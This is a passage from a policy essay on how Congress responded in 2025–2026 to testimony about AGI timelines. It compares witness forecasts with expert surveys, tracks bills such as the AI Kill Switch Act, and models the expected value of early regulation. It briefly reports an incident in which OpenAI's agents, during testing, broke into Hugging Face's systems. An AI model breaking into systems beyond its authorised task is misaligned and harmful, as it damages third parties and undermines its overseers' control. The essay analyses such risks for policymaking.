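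Voters also did not clearly ask for action on superintelligence. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. But the question combined two subjects, and the answers may partly reflect opposition to data centers, which can raise local electricity bills and use a lot of water. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. A September poll by AP and the research organization NORC is better evidence about AI itself. It found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though people can think that because they worry about jobs or schoolwork, not only extinction.

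### Did testimony change members' minds?

A hearing can't have caused a bill that members had already written, although the witnesses may have spoken to them privately before they wrote it.

| Date | Warning, incident or testimony | Action by members |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2023 | Altman, Marcus, Amodei, Bengio and Russell testify | – |
| September 2023 | – | Blumenthal and Hawley publish their framework |
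| September 2024 | Toner, Saunders and other insiders testify | – |
| September 2025 | – | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their testing bill |
| July 21, 2026 | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face breach | – |
| July 23 | – | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| September 3 | – | Sanders and Casar announce their plan for a ban |
| September 8 | Coxon announces his resignation | – |
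| September 9 | – | Luna asks for a special session; Gottheimer and Lawler announce the Stop Rogue AI Act |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower development | – |
| September 16 | Hinton, Cotra and Tegmark brief members privately | Paul blocks Kennedy's bill |
| September 23–24 | – | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill |
| September 29 | – | Hawley outlines his liability bill in a newspaper |
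| September 30 | Kokotajlo, Hobbhahn, Painter and others testify | – |
| November 5 | METR reports faster AI research at Anthropic | – |
| November 19 | – | Trahan outlines her rewritten FRONTIER Act |

The September 30 hearing came too late to have prompted the bills of that summer and fall. Hawley described his liability bill in *The Washington Post* the day before he heard the witnesses, and Sanders announced his ban almost two weeks before he brought Hinton to Congress. Members who organize hearings and briefings often invite people who will support what the members already want to do.

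Coxon's resignation best explains why so many legislators made statements in the second week of September. Luna posted one day after Coxon did, and Solender had counted dozens of similar calls before Amodei published his essay. The resignation can't explain the two main House bills or Sanders's plan, because all three were public by September 3. It also came during a midterm campaign, when members had an unusually strong reason to speak publicly about a subject that worried voters.

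The Hugging Face breach had a clearer effect on legislation. Gottheimer and Lawler cited it when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It is less certain that the breach led to the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu and Moran introduced that bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is very little time to draft a bill and find a co-sponsor from the other party. The bill also covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that companies offer to others, whereas the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran had probably been working on the bill already and saw a good moment to introduce it.

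Congress began talking about special sessions almost two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach alone did not create the urgency in September. Members were on recess for much of that time, though, which may explain some of the delay.

The strongest evidence that testimony influenced legislators comes from 2023. Blumenthal and Hawley led the subcommittee that heard Altman propose a licensing agency in May, and their framework in September included one. Other people had also suggested licensing, but the framework's timing and content are consistent with Altman's influence. Kennedy may be another example. In 2023 he asked about AI killing everyone, and three years later he warned the Senate about AI that improves itself. Trahan's new rules on self-improving AI followed both Kokotajlo's testimony on the subject and METR's report, and she may have been responding to either or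 neither.

Testimony can also be useful to members who already agree with it. After the elections, Sanders cited Hinton, a Nobel laureate, to support his call for a pause, though Hinton was not the reason he had adopted that position.

Better evidence would be a count of how often members mentioned AGI, superintelligence or extinction in the weeks before and after each event, or the same survey given to members both times. No such count or survey of Congress appears to have been published. Tech Policy Press tracks lawmakers' promises to investigate technology companies, not their beliefs about AI timelines. Solender's "dozens" is a reporter's estimate of how many members spoke up, and it leaves out those who heard the same warnings and said nothing.

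Some of the silent members were unpersuaded. The ranking Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because its staff could learn about the subject so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to.

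## How much weight should legislators give to this testimony?

At the Senate hearing of September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn said that AI companies might automate AI research within about two years. None of the other three witnesses offered a later date. The senators could have heard from Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, or from LeCun, who doubts that language models can reach human level. Agreement among witnesses picked by a committee is much weaker evidence than the same agreement in a random sample of researchers.

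### Who gets invited

Committees don't always choose witnesses who expect AGI soon. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach writes that industry supplied ten of 16 witnesses, but 21 people testified. By her own list, eight worked for technology companies, and she counts Marcus and Bengio as partly industry. Few of the 21 discussed when AGI might arrive, partly because two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes. Among those who did, the estimates ranged from as little as three years (Saunders) to perhaps fifty (Marcus).

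Industry witnesses can also be reassuring, as Meserole was at the House cybersecurity hearing in June 2026. Two of the four people on Hendrix's witness list for that hearing represented the large AI companies.

A better check is to compare witnesses' forecasts with surveys about the same event. Kokotajlo's 2028 and the LEAP experts' 2050 are dates for different events, so the 22-year gap between them is not a like-for-like comparison. The table gives three closer comparisons.

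| Event | Kokotajlo or his group | Survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | October 2026 to February 2027, if the task length doubles every four months | 2030 (LEAP experts); 2028 (superforecasters) | Three to four years; one to two years |
| AI does AI research | 50% chance for the whole process by the end of 2028 | 50% chance by 2042 of writing a paper good enough for a top conference (AI Impacts, 2023) | About 14 years |
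| AI can do all desk work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35% chance by about 2047 (LEAP experts) | Almost 20 years |

The first row uses the doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in April and METR's results from that spring. For the last row, I removed the panel's assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 and assumed that the probability rises evenly between the dates the panel published.

The gap nearly disappears for the nearest milestone but is still almost 20 years for desk work, so differences in the events being forecast explain only part of it. The last two comparisons are also imperfect. The AI Impacts answers are three years old, and writing one good paper is easier than running a research program. Kokotajlo's group forecast desk work after METR's November report and assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down, whereas the LEAP experts answered in the spring without that assumption.

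Other researchers also take automated AI research seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities, and 20 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive progress. But this sample also has a selection problem, because the team invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations.

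Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and several academics with no stated company post. Their date is close to Kokotajlo's, though automating months-long projects falls short of automating the whole process.

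Somebody could settle the matter by putting Kokotajlo's exact question to a random sample of researchers, including company staff. If their median were 2030, selection would hardly matter, but if it were 2040, senators would know they had heard from people with unusually early dates.

### What speakers stand to gain

When company leaders call AI dangerous, they also tell investors that it is powerful. Large AI companies can also profit from regulation. An audit that costs $5 million is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it would use up half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed rules could hold back open-source developers and concentrate power in a few companies. LeCun considers this concentration of power the greatest danger and, according to TVW, fears "capture and centralized control of AI" because AI will control what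 information people see.

But the big companies have not all supported safety rules. In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists Anthropic among the supporters and Google and Meta among the opponents. If such rules simply protected large companies from small ones, Google and Meta should have supported the bill. Anthropic may still have expected it to hurt Meta, which gave its models away, more than it hurt Anthropic.

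Skeptics have interests as well. LeCun opposed SB 1047 while he worked for Meta, so a legislator who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his job should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason.

A witness's self-interest can also explain opposite positions, and then it doesn't help much in judging either one. In 2023, Altman asked senators to create a licensing agency, though he said that new laws should not stop smaller companies or open-source work. Leach considers this concern for small companies misleading, since the largest companies often buy start-ups or hire away their founders. By 2025, Altman opposed licensing. A critic can say that each position suited OpenAI when Altman took it.

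People outside the companies have interests at stake too. Kokotajlo's organization would seem less important if AGI were fifty years away, and METR and Apollo Research would probably get more work if Congress required outside testing. But Kokotajlo told the senators that he had left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. Giving up that job is good evidence that he means what he says, though not that he is right, and legislators hear less from colleagues who saw the same systems and stayed.

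He proposed a test for telling real restraint from regulatory capture: if companies are truly slowing down, the trends toward automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI will slow too. The test would expose empty promises, but it wouldn't rule out capture, because a rule could slow the two leaders a little and ruin their smaller rivals. Legislators should also look at who a bill covers and what each company lobbies for in private. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, exempts a company if it earns less than $500 million a year from a system, so the bill would be poorly suited to crushing start-ups.

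### Can anyone forecast this?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, and Sarma and colleagues describe two deeper problems. AI's abilities are uneven, so a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on which fields remain. Researchers may also lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data won't end their dispute. Legislators could therefore mistake a figure such as "50% by the end of 2028" for a measurement when it is closer to a hunch.

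Experts have trouble forecasting even narrow questions. Soon after LEAP's survey in late 2025, AI reached a programming score that the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Some evidence also comes from very small samples. METR questioned only eight experts and ten superforecasters in its pilot survey on whether automated research would speed up AI progress.

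Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that policymakers can't avoid guessing how large a technology's benefits and harms will be when they decide whether to rush it or regulate it carefully. She would rather they used the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She does not claim that the survey forecasts are reliable, and thinks they are a better reason for urgent analysis than for acting on the exact numbers.

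I think she is right that legislators who ignore expert forecasts still rely on a forecast of their own. A legislator who puts off a law until 2030 is assuming that it probably won't be needed before then. But her reply doesn't show that hearing a number improves anyone's judgment. Kokotajlo told the senators that his 50% was a guess, and some of them may have given it more weight than he did.

Legislators can also use forecasts without relying on a particular year. Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift toward earlier dates a strong signal and specific dates weak ones, though they warn that forecasters share social networks and may repeat one another's mistakes. They compare AGI to a conflict over Taiwan, which defense planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

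Researchers could test whether numbers mislead people. They could give some congressional staff testimony that includes probabilities and give others the same testimony without them, then ask both groups what the witness believes and how sure the witness is. If the staff who saw numbers understood the witness less well, the objection would be much stronger.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

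Critics worry that thinking about extinction will lead legislators to neglect fraud, discrimination and other harms AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract people from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may in turn have caused the worry about extinction. A version about influence is more plausible, because executives who oppose regulation and promise to regulate themselves could well distract people from harms their products already cause.

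Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). This is the best experimental evidence, and it is mildly reassuring, but it covers only individual readers. A committee can hold only a limited number of hearings and has limited staff, so it could neglect present harms even if every member still cared about them.

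Leach argues that promised benefits drew attention away from present harms in the hearings she studied. Altman told senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. However, Leach had no comparison group, so she can't show that senators would otherwise have spent more time on scams or pollution.

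Congress has made publishing intimate deepfakes a crime but has not restricted advanced AI, so its record doesn't suggest that concern about extinction has crowded out everything else. Interest in extinction could even increase the time spent on present harms. If a committee increased its AI hearings from ten hours to 30, and the share on present harms fell from 80% to 40%, those harms would get 12 hours instead of eight. Researchers could check this by comparing the hearing hours, staff and bills devoted to present harms before and after September 2026.

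### Acting before the experts agree

The argument for acting now has four premises:

1. Dangerous AI might arrive before a law passed later could take effect.
2. A law already in force would reduce the harm.
3. Congress can't wait for clear evidence and still act in time.
4. Acting too early would cost less than the harm that the law can be expected to prevent.

The claim that dangerous AI might arrive soon is fairly easy to accept, because it doesn't require AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published in 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage. The forecast chance of this happening by 2031, if it happened at all, was one in four. Together, these forecasts imply a roughly 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

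It is harder to establish whether a law would help. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' private use of AI for research or don't specify what to report, so regulators might not know when to intervene. A poorly designed law could also do harm, for example by restricting AI that defends computer networks.

Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. That is true if the explosion happens, but they also describe things that could slow it, including shortages of computing power and training runs that take months. If progress were slower, smaller accidents would probably give Congress some warning. Congress would still have to act on it, and the Hugging Face breach had led to no new law by early December.

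The harm from acting early is easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the products that companies never built. It may include deaths. The LEAP experts, for example, expect far fewer people to die of diseases such as malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. A law that delayed useful medical research could therefore do serious harm without bankrupting any start-ups.

### A law that takes three years

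Suppose a law needs three years to take effect because an agency must first hire staff and write rules. Congress can pass it now or wait until dangerous AI arrives. Suppose also that the AI arrives within the next three years, with any time equally likely. Passing the law now would then leave people unprotected for 18 months on average, compared with three years if Congress waits.

Suppose also that the AI does $100 billion of damage a year. A license requirement for the most powerful systems would prevent half of that, so passing it 18 months sooner would save $75 billion. Passing it now would cost an extra $20 billion in paperwork and lost products, whether or not the AI arrived. If p is the chance of arrival within three years, then

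expected gain from acting now = p × $75 billion − $20 billion

Acting now loses $12.5 billion on average at a 10% chance and gains $17.5 billion at a 50% chance. The table also includes a cheaper law and a much broader one, again with invented costs.

| Law | Extra cost of acting now | Saving if AI arrives | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and audits for the largest developers | $1 billion | $15 billion | $0.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
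| Licenses for the most powerful systems | $20 billion | $75 billion | −$12.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Licenses for every AI product | $100 billion | $90 billion | −$91 billion | −$55 billion |

Under both Kokotajlo's forecast and the LEAP panel's, requiring reports and audits is worth it and licensing every product is a mistake, so a legislator could decide on those two laws without choosing between the forecasts. The choice matters only for the license on powerful systems, which is worth passing now if the chance of arrival is above about 27%.

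The example leaves out the possibility that AI arrives after the third year. A law passed now would already be in force by then, so acting now would save the full three years of protection, worth $150 billion for the license on powerful systems. A further 10% chance of a late arrival would add $15 billion to the expected gain. The license law would then be worth passing even in the 10% case, provided it cost little to keep in force.

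A high chance of early arrival is also a reason to make the law work faster. If the agency needed one year instead of three, a law passed now would leave people unprotected for only two months on average. At a 50% chance of arrival, that improvement would be worth another $33 billion.

If the AI doesn't arrive, the country will have spent $20 billion on a licensing system it didn't need, and large companies may have used the rules to shut out competitors. Congress could limit this loss by making the law expire after five years unless members renew it.

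Some policies make sense regardless of when AGI arrives. Rules for AI break-ins are one example, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company. Sarma and colleagues give three others: technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if dangerous AI is coming soon, and waiting for job losses before helping workers makes sense only if change is slow. Even then, governments need years to set up retraining and better unemployment insurance.

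Dollar figures are a poor measure of the harm from extinction or anything close to it. If AI progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert gives a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. A law that reduced this to 0.9% would save about 800,000 lives on average, enough to justify almost any cost. But a law that raised the risk by the same amount, perhaps by moving development to a less careful country, would do as much harm. When the stakes are this high, whether a law reduces the danger can matter more than whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2032.

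### Questions for a witness

A legislator can learn a lot by asking a witness which event they are forecasting. A senator could easily have mistaken Kokotajlo's forecast about AI research for one about everyone's job. It helps to ask whether people would still be needed, whether the forecast covers physical work, and whether the system would be on sale or only in private use.

Legislators can next ask the witness for a probability by particular years, such as 2028, 2030 and 2040. That would have clarified what Hobbhahn meant by "could". The witness should also say whether the figures assume that nobody slows AI development.

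Much of the evidence about automated research comes from AI companies' own measurements, so legislators should ask which results an outsider has checked. They can also ask who pays the witness and whether the witness's organization would gain from the policy under discussion.

Finally, members can ask witnesses what would change their estimates, and by how much. Kokotajlo could say how far he would move his date if AI still couldn't reliably complete eight-hour tasks at the end of 2027. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could say how far they would move theirs if AI completed software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automated more than half of AI research, two signs that Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for. Committee staff can write down the answers and invite the same witnesses back a year later.
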